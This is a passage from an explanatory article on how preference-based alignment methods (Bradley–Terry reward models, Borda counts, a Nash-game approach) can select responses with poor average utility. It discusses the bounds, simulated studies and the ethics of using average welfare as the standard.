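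If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step, so the last response gets the highest reward. The Nash guarantee still holds, because the game uses each pair's win rate regardless of how often the developer compared that pair. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, also fits Bradley–Terry scores and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

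All these bounds assume unlimited votes. In the proof for the Nash approach, the number of judges needed grows with the inverse square of the probability of drawing the rarest response. The bounds are lowest when s is close to zero, but each vote is then little better than a coin toss.

### A useful strategy that loses most comparisons

Comparisons can miss the best option even when the judges agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as the voters and a model's strategies for answering them as the candidates. They consider a model that can't tell three questions apart and must use the same strategy for all of them. These numbers fit their example:

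| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The careful strategy is the most useful overall, but it isn't the best on any single question, so Borda wrongly picks the direct one. The direct strategy also beats each of the others on two questions out of three, so majority counting, mean log-odds and the game would pick it too.

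Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why preference training is poor at teaching models to check and correct their own reasoning. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found one correct answer in which the model backtracked and one in which it didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This shows that the judge favors answers without unnecessary backtracking. But because every answer was correct, the test left out the cases where backtracking prevents a mistake, which are the ones where a careful answer should win.

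They also prove that, with noiseless comparisons, for any pretrained model and any training method there is some set of utilities that makes the result worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. As a remedy, they propose collecting some numerical ratings as well. They cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant, using a number of ratings that grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. The ratings would have to track real usefulness, which is hard to ensure.

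Zhao and colleagues also doubt that developers can rely on noise to reveal strength of preference, since nobody can check the assumed link between the two. They show that under a different link, where the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their utilities, distortion can again grow with the number of strategies. The finite bounds above therefore depend heavily on the assumed link.

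### Worst cases and typical cases

Measured losses are much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person in the training set, limited each policy's KL divergence from a uniform choice to 0.5, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups. The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, so s was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Even so, the Nash approach's average distortion was only 1.28 in whichever group did worst.

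Part of the reason is that the choice of coffee mattered little. Picking one of the four at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, lower than the Nash approach's. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Random choice did worse than the Nash approach there, with a distortion of 1.74 compared with 1.36. Neither study included a Bradley–Terry reward model, so they can't show whether the order of the worst-case bounds holds in ordinary cases.

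That order may not hold in every case, because the rule with the best guarantee could still do slightly worse on most prompts. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also questions whether the Nash approach's pessimistic objective suits fine-tuning. The bounds are most useful as warnings about particular conditions, such as when most of the responses being compared are ones the model will never write.

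### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Average utility is meaningful only if a utility of 0.5 represents the same benefit for everyone. Gölz and colleagues' model gives all judges the same s, so in effect it measures strength of feeling by how steadily a person chooses. This favours steady judges, as averaging log-odds within judges does. A common alternative is to rescale each person's utilities to the same total, which gives everyone similar weight but treats someone who barely cares about the answer like someone who badly needs it.

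The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If every judge values one response at 0.02 and another at 0.01, choosing the worse one gives a distortion of 2, although judges prefer the better one only 51% of the time. Adding 0.5 to both utilities leaves the choices unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.02. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge this mismatch between choices, which depend on differences in utility, and distortion, which is a ratio.

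For a chatbot, a natural zero for utility is an answer that is no use to anyone. Harmful answers would then have negative utility, which none of these bounds covers. A low distortion is therefore not evidence that a rule avoids harmful answers.

### Whether average welfare is the right standard

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the average of users' utilities as the target for a reward model, because a policy's expected social welfare depends only on those averages. A small group with a lot at stake can therefore outweigh a larger group with little. In the Pell Grant example, this standard would favour mentioning the grant if the harm that omitting it does to students who need it exceeded the slight benefit to everyone else.

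A supporter of majority rule may not see high distortion as a failure. In the example where every contest was tied, suppose the 81.3% valued the ordinary responses at slightly more than 0.1. The special response would then lose every contest by majority, but its average utility would still be more than twice that of any other response. Choosing it would give most people an answer worth nothing to them. Whether the minority's larger gain justifies that is an ethical question that more votes would not answer.

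Average welfare doesn't reliably protect minorities either, since a large enough group with moderate preferences can outweigh a small group with intense ones. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which people or groups bear the loss, and treats maximizing average welfare and limiting harm as different goals for choosing among the same possible outcomes.

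Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups by letting the model answer different people differently. Given enough comparisons, their method brings the distortion bound for every group close to F at the same time, even when the groups overlap. In the coffee study, it reduced the worst-group distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. But the developer has to name the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to, so the guarantee doesn't cover a minority the developer didn't name.
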